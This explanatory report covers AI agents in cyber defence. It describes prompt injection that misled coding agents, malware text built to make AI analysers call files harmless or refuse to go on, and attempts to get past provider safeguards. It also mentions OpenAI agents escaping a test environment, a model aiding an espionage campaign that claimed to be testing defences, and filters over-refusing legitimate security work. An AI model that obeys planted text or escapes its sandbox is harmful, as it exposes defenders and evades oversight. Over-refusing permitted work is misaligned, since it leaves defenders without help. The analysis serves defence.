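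The researchers demonstrated Friendly Fire in a laboratory, and The Hacker News knew of no use against real victims. They stopped once their program had run, so they did not test how much further an intruder could have gone. Claude Code had also blocked a cruder planted instruction in another library. But The Hacker News also describes a test by the security company Tenet in which text planted in a false bug report misled coding agents 85 per cent of the time.

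According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Milanov and Khlaaf informed both companies of the finding, although neither company's policy on reporting security flaws covers findings of this kind. Neither company had answered a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* appeared, so the coverage includes no reply from them on whether they accept the finding or plan to change their products.

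The AI Now Institute argues that no model update can remove the flaw, because it comes from the way models handle text. It advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees with the diagnosis but rejects the advice. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he thinks the danger comes from giving a single process untrusted material, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. He would separate those powers.

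The experiment supports Mahammadli's narrower conclusion, since it tested agents that had all of those powers at once. An agent that could only read the library could not have run the planted program. AI Now also warns against letting an agent read untrusted material if people will use its output to make security decisions, and nearly all triage and investigation works this way. Even if the powers are separated, an attacker may still persuade the agent to report that a malicious program is harmless. The damage from a false report depends on what else the defender checks before believing it.

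### Malware written to mislead a model or make it refuse

Attackers have already tried to cause false reports of this kind. In 2025 the security company Check Point found a malicious file with text instructing any AI that examined the file to call it harmless. This was the first known case, and the attempt failed, according to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*.

Cloudflare, which protects websites and runs customers' code on its network, found real scripts with similar messages and tested how well the messages worked. According to Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), its researchers took scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and added varying amounts of text designed to make a model classify them as safe. Early results suggested that the added text mostly backfired. In a larger test, detection accuracy fell as low as 12 per cent when the misleading text and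 malicious code were deep inside large bundles of other code, according to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*. The volume of code may account for part of this worst-case drop.

Other attackers try to stop the model from answering at all. In June, Schneier (2026) reported in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that at least one developer had added passages on forbidden subjects to a piece of spyware. The passages do not affect how the spyware runs, but seem intended to confuse a model or make it refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious part. Hugging Face's requests failed without any such planted text, because the genuine evidence looked dangerous.

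Whether the trick works depends largely on the software around the model. If the system lets a file through whenever the model gives no verdict, each refusal becomes a false negative. A safer system treats a missing verdict as a warning and can send the file to another tool or a person. The planted text may even help identify the file as malicious, since ordinary programs are unlikely to contain it. In an article on GuardBreaker, a planted passage of this kind, the security company ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity advises that no single model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and that a lack of output should trigger further checks. An attacker could still slow a small team down by sending it many such files, since these checks create extra work.

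Older methods help here because they work even if a language model refuses to read the file. According to the analysis Schneier quotes, tools that search a file for known patterns or observe what it does still work on the spyware. The systems most at risk are those that pass a file straight to a language model without marking its contents as untrusted.

WWT, a technology company that sells security services, writes that analysts increasingly regard text meant to trigger refusals as a standard part of malware. It also reports that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, now lists the method by name among those seen in real attacks. This listing confirms that attackers use the method, but not that it is common or usually works. Schneier's report of "at least one" developer is a safer guide to how far it had spread by June.

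### Limiting the damage

Since nobody can guarantee that an agent will resist deception, its owner has to limit what a deceived agent can do. The NCSC took this approach in its interim guidance on all kinds of agents, issued on 20 August 2026. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the agency tells organisations to decide first how much freedom an agent needs, and not to rely on the model's built-in safety features.

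The most direct way to limit an agent is to restrict its permissions. A triage agent needs to read telemetry, but not to change settings or see administrators' passwords. If it recommends an action, a separate program that never reads the attacker's text can carry it out, choosing only from a short list that the company has approved. An attacker who deceives the agent can then at most trigger an action on that list. The NCSC warns, as reported in New Business, that one failure of an agent with too many privileges "can quickly become a serious incident". The agency also wants each agent to have its own identity, which lets an organisation see what that agent did. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) notes that an organisation should also be able to shut an agent down.

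When an agent has to handle something dangerous, such as a suspicious file, it can protect the company by working on an isolated machine that holds no credentials and has no connection to the company's network. This would have limited the harm in the Friendly Fire test, where the planted program ran directly on the user's computer. But isolation can fail. The Hacker News reports that researchers found flaws in Claude Code's isolation in 2026, and OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment before they reached Hugging Face. It is therefore safer to keep anything valuable off the isolated machine, so that a program that escapes has no credentials to take.

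An agent's owner can restrict it to actions that are easy to reverse. Disabling Maria's account is better than deleting it, and disconnecting her computer is better than wiping it, which would also destroy evidence. The company can let some changes expire after an hour unless a person confirms them. But reversing an action does not undo the harm it has already caused. If the agent cuts off the warehouse at six in the morning and a manager reconnects it at noon, the company has still lost half a day's deliveries.

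Human approval is the usual safeguard for actions with larger consequences. Heaton describes three arrangements in the NCSC's guidance: the agent only makes suggestions, it acts after a person approves each step, or it acts alone. Approving every step can stop an attack like Friendly Fire, but it also loses most of the time an agent saves. AI Now doubts that this approval works for long, because people under pressure tend to trust automated recommendations, and those who see too many requests stop reading them. If the wholesaler's agent asked for approval only before disabling accounts, it would ask about 25 times a year, and a manager could think about each request. If it asked before every search and command, the manager would soon approve requests without reading them.

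The manager approving an action also needs to see more than the agent's summary, because the attacker's text may have influenced that summary. If the agent has been misled into blaming a harmless account, its explanation will probably sound reasonable. Links to the original records let the manager check the explanation, if the manager knows how to read them. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at West Point's Army Cyber Institute, counts the lack of trust between operators and agents among the main obstacles to using agents responsibly. More trust would speed up approvals, but that would be an improvement only if the agent were trustworthy.

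Government guidance therefore favours gradual adoption. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's government published in May 2026, limits the expected benefits mainly to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Under this guidance, the wholesaler's agent could end the Lisbon sessions at 02:45 on its own and hold the two employees' accounts until morning. For the warehouse account, it would have to phone the manager on duty, so the company would need a manager who answers at that hour on a Saturday.

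## Attacking and defending agents compared

Researchers have begun to test AI agents against each other, which gives some idea of how an agent like the wholesaler's would fare against an intruder that is also an agent. The answer depends a good deal on the network and on what counts as a successful defence.

### Fifteen-minute matches

*Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) reports on 23 matches run on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise breaking into computers and protecting them. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent, both running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The teams had 15 minutes to protect their own machine while breaking into the other's, and a team lost points if its services went down. The defending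 agent had full control of its machine from the start, while the attacking agent knew only its target's address.

| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender found a flaw in its own machine | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
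| Defender did both, and the other team never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders repaired one flaw nearly twice as often as the attackers got in. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 50. But an agent can repair one flaw and leave another open, or keep an intruder out by breaking the service customers use. When a defence counted as a success only if it also kept the services running, the defenders' success rate fell below the attackers' rate. It fell further when a single intrusion counted as failure.

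The study treats these stricter results as near-parity because the remaining differences were not statistically significant, but with 46 teams that is weak evidence of parity. When defenders had to keep services running, the margin of error runs from a 14-point lead for the defenders to a 22-point lead for the attackers. The two sides' rates also measure different tasks, so they don't show which side would win against the other. The attackers failed to enter 33 machines, but the match results show that the defender had repaired nothing on 16 of those, which were probably saved by weak attacking.

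Eleven matches had a winner, and the points for keeping services running decided eight of them. The defending agents were often penalised for changing settings unrelated to the flaw. Chismon describes this danger, though in these matches nobody's deliveries depended on the machine.

The attackers had only fifteen minutes, which left little time for an intrusion in several steps, and only one of them gained full control of a machine. People also had to redirect agents that had lost focus. Two of the authors work at Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that develops the software that ran the agents, and the study urges defenders to adopt tools of this kind.

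### Longer contests on whole networks

Real intrusions cross many machines and can last for days, so the company's researchers moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training and tests. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), unopposed attacking agents had success rates of 41 to 100 per cent across the ranges. With defending agents present, the rates fell to between 0 and 55 per cent.

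A defender running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines on a simulated military network. On an enterprise network the attacker still got in, but it took three times as long and compromised 45 per cent fewer machines. A smaller model from Alias, which customers can run on their own computers, did as well as Opus on the military network. On the enterprise network it detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, ten times faster than Opus. The researchers concluded that monitoring was the critical factor, because every attacker that moved between machines used credentials, as an employee would.

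The same researchers then ran 20 contests in which the attacker, again Opus 4.6, imitated one of five state-backed hacking groups (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic APTs*). The defender had 30 minutes to change passwords and tighten firewalls before the attacker arrived, and both agents then worked for about five and a half hours. The defenders lost all ten contests on the enterprise network, where the attacker took over between two and 12 machines. On the military network, all ten ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The pattern was the same whichever model defended and whichever hacking group the attacker imitated.

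The network therefore seems to have mattered more than the agents. In the earlier work, an unopposed attacker needed about four hours to take over the enterprise network completely and about 48 hours for the military one. A five-and-a-half-hour attack on the military network might well have fallen short of a complete takeover even without a defender. The researchers observed that the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans long before time was up. But without undefended runs of equal length, it is hard to know how much the defending agents limited the attacks.

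The losses on the enterprise network are more informative. In eight of the ten contests, the attacker seized the software that the defender used to manage its machines and controlled the network through it. A defensive agent needs tools that reach every machine, and an attacker who captures them gets the same reach. *Synthetic APTs* also misquotes the group's April result as a reduction "by 0–55%", when the original reported a reduction to 0–55 per cent, a much better result for the defenders.

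### Containing an attack and repairing flaws

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a more restricted kind of defender. Its agents read a limited set of telemetry and submit a report in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries out the requested action only if it is on an approved list. The researchers ran 18 trials of an attack modelled on the ransomware group DarkSide on a small company network. The agent blocked the right traffic and contained the attack in 13 of them.

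In four of the five failures, the agent's report didn't match the required format, so the software rejected it. In the fifth, the agent decided that no action was necessary. Formatting errors are probably easier to fix than errors of judgement, although an intruder benefits equally from both. Every trial contained a real attack, so the results don't show how often the agents would have cut off an innocent employee.

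The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was a large public test of automated repair. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They did this with no intruder working against them and no customers using the software. Balassone and colleagues cite the competition as a demonstration of automated patching, but note that few tests require a defender to keep services running while under attack. The competition's success rate is much higher than the 23.9 per cent in their own matches, but the two rates are for different tasks.

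*COHORT* (2026), a paper on using simulated attacks to strengthen networks, observes that most defensive agents still operate in abstract simulators or follow prepared responses. The attackers in the Alias contests also ran on models that newer ones now far outperform.

### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

The AI Security Institute tests how far models can get through a simulated company network without help. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one such network, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it in three. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, nothing was actively defending the network.

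The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The earlier networks had contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) explains that Zero Energy had none, so a model had to find its own way through a network that people had tried to make secure.

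OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its networks before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

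The models had advantages that an outsider attacking a real company would lack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Other tests also show attack skills improving quickly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real systems. The success rate rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class. In separate tests that require a model to carry out a whole attack and recover from its own failures, the average success rate rose from 27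 to 59 per cent.

### What an unwatched network leaves out

The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its networks lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. An agent there can scan the same machine a hundred times, set off alerts with each failure, and carry on. On a defended network, any of those alerts could lead someone to notice the agent and cancel the credentials it depends on.

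The time an attack takes therefore matters far more than the scores indicate. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance every hour of detecting an intruder and shutting it out for good. An intruder that needs 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would succeed about 20 per cent of the time. One that needs 42.6 hours, like GPT-6 Astra, would succeed about 1 per cent of the time. Both models scored 100 per cent on the unwatched network. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and an agent that knew it was being watched might act more quietly, but the example shows how an agent with a perfect attack score can still be likely to fail against a defender.

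An unwatched test doesn't always make the attack unrealistically easy, though. Many companies have weaker networks than Zero Energy, and some have nobody watching in practice. According to a summary by the security firm Security Arsenal, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had a team of testers attack two organisations, and they took full control of both networks. One organisation's defenders detected nothing, so the institute's conditions would have been fairly realistic for that organisation.

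### The case for ordinary defences

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks defenders should stop trying to fight AI with AI. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), he points out that very fast attacks are not new. In 2003 the worm SQL Slammer doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds, and a language model is slow by comparison. In attacks on particular companies, people still do much of the work by hand after the first break-in. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2025 intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. That time was already shrinking before criminals had useful language models.

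Hutchins argues that a company often loses after raising the alarm. An analyst declares an incident, but the intruder keeps going while other departments discuss what to do. If containment takes 30 minutes, even an AI that triages the alert instantly will lose to an average human intruder. He would rather prevent most of the damage in advance by protecting stored credentials, giving each account only the privileges it needs, and blocking connections between machines that have no reason to communicate. For clear signs of credential theft, he would have ordinary security software isolate the machine and lock the account immediately, without a language model.

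In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos reaches a similar view from the Hugging Face intrusion. He writes that the attack used familiar methods, was "loud", and set off existing detections. He thinks the same signals reveal human and AI intruders, although AI makes the attack faster.

There is good evidence that ordinary security controls hamper agents. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether attacking agents could keep their access to a system after breaking in. Across 128 tasks, turning on the system's own security controls cut the agents' success rates by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5 and 13.3 per cent. The agents often mistook a security block for an ordinary error and got stuck retrying.

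Real intrusions fit this too. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and Martin reported in September that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. In November, the NCSC wrote that the agent-driven attacks it was seeing exploited no new weaknesses and that good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency also found the attacks noisy and easy to detect.

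But some of Hutchins's evidence is now out of date. He cited Mythos Preview's three successes in ten on The Last Ones, a deliberately vulnerable network, and estimated that each success had cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human intruders instead. On Zero Energy, a harder network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time for a median of $168. His argument about cost therefore no longer holds, though his objection that nobody was defending the network still does. Zero Energy also followed many of the practices he recommends in general terms, so good preparation alone may not stop the best models if they have hours to work undisturbed.

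Hutchins also wrote that attackers were hardly using AI agents. The NCSC's November statement describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. Attackers were using agent software designed for authorised security testing, which was reportedly also used in an October break-in at the European Commission. The total number of attacks may not have risen, since some intruders may have switched tools. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws.

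McKerchar's account of Hugging Face is accurate but incomplete. Existing detections did catch the agents, but those detections included a language model that triaged the alerts, and nobody cut the agents off until they had spread widely.

Both McKerchar and the NCSC accept that future agents may be quieter. McKerchar thinks stealth is hard for models to learn, because there is no large public record of it to train on and training on coding tasks doesn't reward going unnoticed. The noisy attacks the NCSC has seen are consistent with that. Even if agents remain noisy, they may help people build tools that are harder to detect. Sophos found an intruder running a dozen agents to test ways of evading security software on computers. The agents produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques in days, where Sophos would have expected weeks.

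### The case that people are too slow

The opposing argument is that human responders cannot keep up. The NCSC is sceptical about handing defence to agents today, but it uses this argument to justify its Cyber Shield programme. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* quotes the agency's concern that attackers could "move at machine speed and greater scale". According to the article, AI can already cut the time needed to scout a target and find its flaws from weeks to minutes.

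The intrusions of 2025 and 2026 support the claim about speed. An intruder who gains administrative rights in eight minutes, as in the attack Sysdig recorded in November 2025, leaves defenders no time to confer before responding. But human intruders can be as fast. In the quickest CrowdStrike case in Hutchins's article, the intruder reached a second system in 27 seconds. Speed is therefore a reason to automate containment whether the attacker is a human or an AI, and Hutchins agrees.

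Hutchins and the NCSC disagree partly about whether a person has to approve the action. Chismon worries about defenders breaking live systems, while Hutchins replies in effect that a company can reconnect a computer but cannot undo a ransomware attack. Each is right about some alerts. Employees rarely do anything that looks like credential theft, so software can isolate a machine on that signal with few false alarms. But an unusual login, such as one from Lisbon by somebody on leave, is usually harmless. If the wholesaler locked every account that produced one, it would act against about 995 employees a year to stop five intruders.

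A defending agent is most useful for those ambiguous alerts, because it can check the calendar, the forwarding rule and the colleague's account faster than a person can. Attacking agents that use stolen credentials are likely to produce many such alerts, since a valid account gives a simple rule little evidence of an intrusion. Protecting the credentials, as Hutchins recommends, would reduce the number of these alerts but wouldn't resolve the rest.

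The argument from volume is harder to test. At $168 a run, an attacker could try 100 networks for less than $17,000, whereas 100 companies would each have to pay someone to be on duty. Hugging Face gives some evidence that AI helps with volume within a single case, since its agents worked through the intruder's log in hours, but they did so after the intruder had gone. This leaves open whether an agent can keep pace with thousands of actions during an attack, when a wrong conclusion may let the intruder continue.

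Hutchins calls AI defence against AI attackers a hypothesis, and there is still little direct evidence. In the Alias contests on the enterprise network, defending agents slowed the attacker in one study and lost every contest in the next. No human team defended the same network, with or without an agent's help, so the contests cannot show whether people would have done better.

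## How hosted models filter security work

A defending agent on a hosted model can do its job only if the provider lets its requests through. Suppose the deceptive email to Maria, the wholesaler's bookkeeper, had a script attached. An investigator gives the script to a hosted model and asks which passwords it collects and where it sends them. The request has to get past the refusals trained into the model, the classifiers that scan the exchange, and the monitoring of the customer's account.

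OpenAI has described such a system for its coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic has described one for Claude Fable. Fable and Claude Mythos share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict cyber safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current versions, released on 9 November.

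### Refusals trained into the model

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining dangerous requests and for helping with harmless ones. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page on the Codex system of early 2026, gives stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious request that the model learns to refuse. The investigator asks for help understanding a program that steals credentials, which is a different request but uses many of the same words.

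The model can read the whole conversation, so it can consider the investigator's explanation that the script came from a phishing email. But it cannot check that explanation. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they were doing defensive testing, and it helped them.

Refusals also vary from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biology rather than cyber requests, but it shows how much classifiers can add to a model's own refusals. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused a set of dangerous requests when its classifiers were switched off, while the versions with full safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without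 the classifiers.

### Classifiers that read the request and the answer

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems that check both what a user asks for and what the model produces. Checking the answer helps when a harmless-looking request leads to dangerous output, but it can also block the investigator after the question has passed. An answer about the script might trigger the classifier by quoting the part that collects passwords.

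In a later post, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories and explains how it wants Fable 5's classifiers to treat each one.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing, improving or debugging malware; sending stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Testing a system by trying to break in; writing exploits; finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit such work to trusted users |
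| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Log analysis; incident response; reverse engineering malware; fixing known flaws | Allow |

Reverse engineering malware means working out what a malicious program does, so the investigator's request is benign by this standard. Hugging Face's requests were also benign, since its staff were analysing logs in response to an intrusion. If Anthropic's classifiers blocked them, the blocks were false positives by Anthropic's own definition.

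Similar requests can fall into different categories, however. If the script crashes on the investigator's isolated machine and they ask the model to get it running so they can observe it, they are asking it to debug malware, which Anthropic prohibits. The company acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but it blocks them because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders.

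Anthropic says that legitimate work in the high-risk category differs from an attack in who is doing it and under what authority. A classifier that reads only the text of an exchange cannot verify either.

### How a score becomes a decision

The provider has to choose a threshold, the score above which its classifier blocks an exchange. Suppose the score is the probability that a request is harmful, and the investigator's request scores 3 per cent. Out of 100 requests with that score, 97 would be legitimate. Blocking all 100 can still make sense if the three harmful ones could do enough damage.

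Call the probability p, the harm from answering a harmful request H, and the cost of blocking a legitimate one C. Blocking does less harm on average than answering when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the provider should block any request with more than a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, and the investigator gets an answer. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent and the provider blocks the investigator's request. The numbers are invented, but they show why a provider might knowingly block requests that are probably harmless.

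Anthropic does this deliberately and calls it a "safety margin". A request has to look "very clearly safe" to avoid triggering the classifier. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In Fable 5.1's system card, the document that reports a model's tests and risks, Anthropic says it chose a wider margin because the model had become more capable at cyber tasks. In the formula, a more capable model raises H and so lowers the threshold. By the same reasoning, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 lighter safeguards because it is much weaker than Mythos 5 at such tasks.

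The harm from a mistaken block also varies between users. A student who cannot get a script explained misses an evening's exercise, while an investigator with an intruder still in the network may lose the time needed to save a database. A single threshold applies equally to both, and user verification schemes are one attempt to tell them apart.

### Rerouting to a weaker model

A provider can refuse a flagged request or pass it to a less capable model. When Fable 5 launched, flagged cyber requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 still sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

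Rerouting makes a strict threshold easier to justify, because a false positive does less harm when the investigator still gets an answer, and an attacker gets only the weaker model's help. Anthropic writes in its system card for Fable 5 that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers reroute so many of them to Opus 4.8. The weaker model may be good enough to analyse a short script attached to an email.

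The weaker model may not be capable enough for harder evidence, and it has its own safeguards. Hugging Face reportedly had requests blocked on Opus as well as Fable, so passing them from Fable to Opus might not have solved its problem.

OpenAI's early system for Codex could affect more than the flagged request. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as "High" in cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating and managing dangerous abilities. Classifiers scanned for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. To get the newer model back, the customer had to join Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's verified-access programme. The investigator's question about one script could therefore have left the wholesaler with a weaker model for unrelated programming work.

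OpenAI recognised that verification would not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. It also asked customers to report mistaken rerouting. Each request's records showed which model had answered, but at first only a test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice of rerouting.

Customers who aren't clearly told that a request has gone to a different model may think the original model has got worse. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, many users believed that Anthropic had made it less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that outside tests showed the model was unchanged, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. An investigator who misses the switch may trust a weaker analysis more than they should.

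GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to OpenAI (2026). At launch it would review code for security problems but not create exploits, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that trusted users were to get more access later. Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, are also rated Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The safeguards for these models still have separate layers. Mowshowitz's review of their system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), covers safety training and real-time safeguards under separate headings.

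### Monitoring an account over time

A provider can detect misuse across a series of requests that it would miss in a single request. Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse after the event, and this kind of monitoring caught the 2025 espionage campaign. Claude had carried out tasks for the campaign because each one looked harmless enough on its own.

The wholesaler's account would probably look ordinary because it has one malicious script among months of questions about invoices and deliveries. A security company that examines hundreds of malicious files a day might look much more suspicious, although it has a better reason to ask about them. Monitoring can therefore help an occasional defender but count against a full-time one, unless the provider knows what the company does.

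The provider has to keep its customers' traffic to look for patterns in it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic required 30-day retention of all Fable 5 traffic at launch. If the investigator submits records containing customers' addresses or working passwords, Anthropic keeps a copy for a month. Hugging Face avoided this by running its analysis on its own machines.

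Account monitoring is also slower than a classifier and covers only one provider's service. It may not identify the right person. The French-speaking activist, for example, used stolen access keys, so the activity appeared under other customers' accounts.

A provider can suspend an account that it concludes is being misused. An attacker then has to find another account or model, but a mistaken suspension could end the AI's part in an investigation if all the investigator's tools depend on that account.

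### How often the filters are wrong

The most useful error rate for defenders would be the share of legitimate security requests that a provider blocks, but the figures the companies have announced measure other things.

Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. This average covers all users and includes biology and chemistry as well as security. If security work made up 4 per cent of sessions, the filters could block all of it and the average could still be below 5 per cent. CovertSwarm, which attacks its customers' systems to test their security, makes the same objection in *Claude Fable 5*, writing that "that 5% is the job" for somebody doing security work.

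Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 overall, and about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity. It still blocks exploit generation and attempts to break into systems for testing.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, and if users were asking for similar things, nearly all the blocks that Fable 5.2 eliminated must have been false positives. At least half of Fable 5.1's cyber blocks, and probably about 60 per cent or more, would then have been mistakes. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which announced an 85 per cent cut in biology fallbacks in August. These estimates of mistaken blocks don't show how many defenders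 were blocked.

Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, gives another partial measure. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower on it than Mythos 5.1. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The safeguards probably interfered with more than 5.1 per cent of the tasks, since the weaker model that received the affected tasks would have completed some of them and Mythos would have failed others anyway.

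OpenAI said on its help page for Codex that it expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and warned that they might occasionally flag work unrelated to security. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. That comparison covers all subjects, so defenders may have gained more or less than other users.

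### The case for the filters

Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could offer Fable's other abilities widely. Without the filters, it might have kept the model from general release, as it did with Mythos Preview. Defenders would then have lost Fable's help with everything, including the tasks the filters now allow. OpenAI similarly describes its safeguards as a precaution meant to slow misuse while supporting legitimate research.

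Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. With its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's hardest network. An unfiltered public version of such a model would give these abilities to anyone with an account.

There is also evidence that the filters work. SC Media reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task in tests without attempts to bypass them. In automated tests with such attempts, 5.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 56.6 per cent on Opus 4.8. Anthropic notes that most of these tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen a success on more realistic ones. Anthropic also says that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that its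 production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion.

The companies' records of real misuse mostly support the use of account monitoring. Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for cyber misuse and disrupted several serious campaigns, though in the best-documented cases the model had already helped the attackers before monitoring caught them. It is harder to tell from these records how many attacks the classifiers prevent, because an attacker who gives up after a block leaves little to report.

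Critics object that some blocks protect nobody. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris on a test in which Fable 5 refused to review code for security flaws, some publicly known and others planted. Moussouris argues that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, so the refusal withheld little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. The company now puts such work in its low-risk category, but still blocks much of it to avoid missing more dangerous requests.

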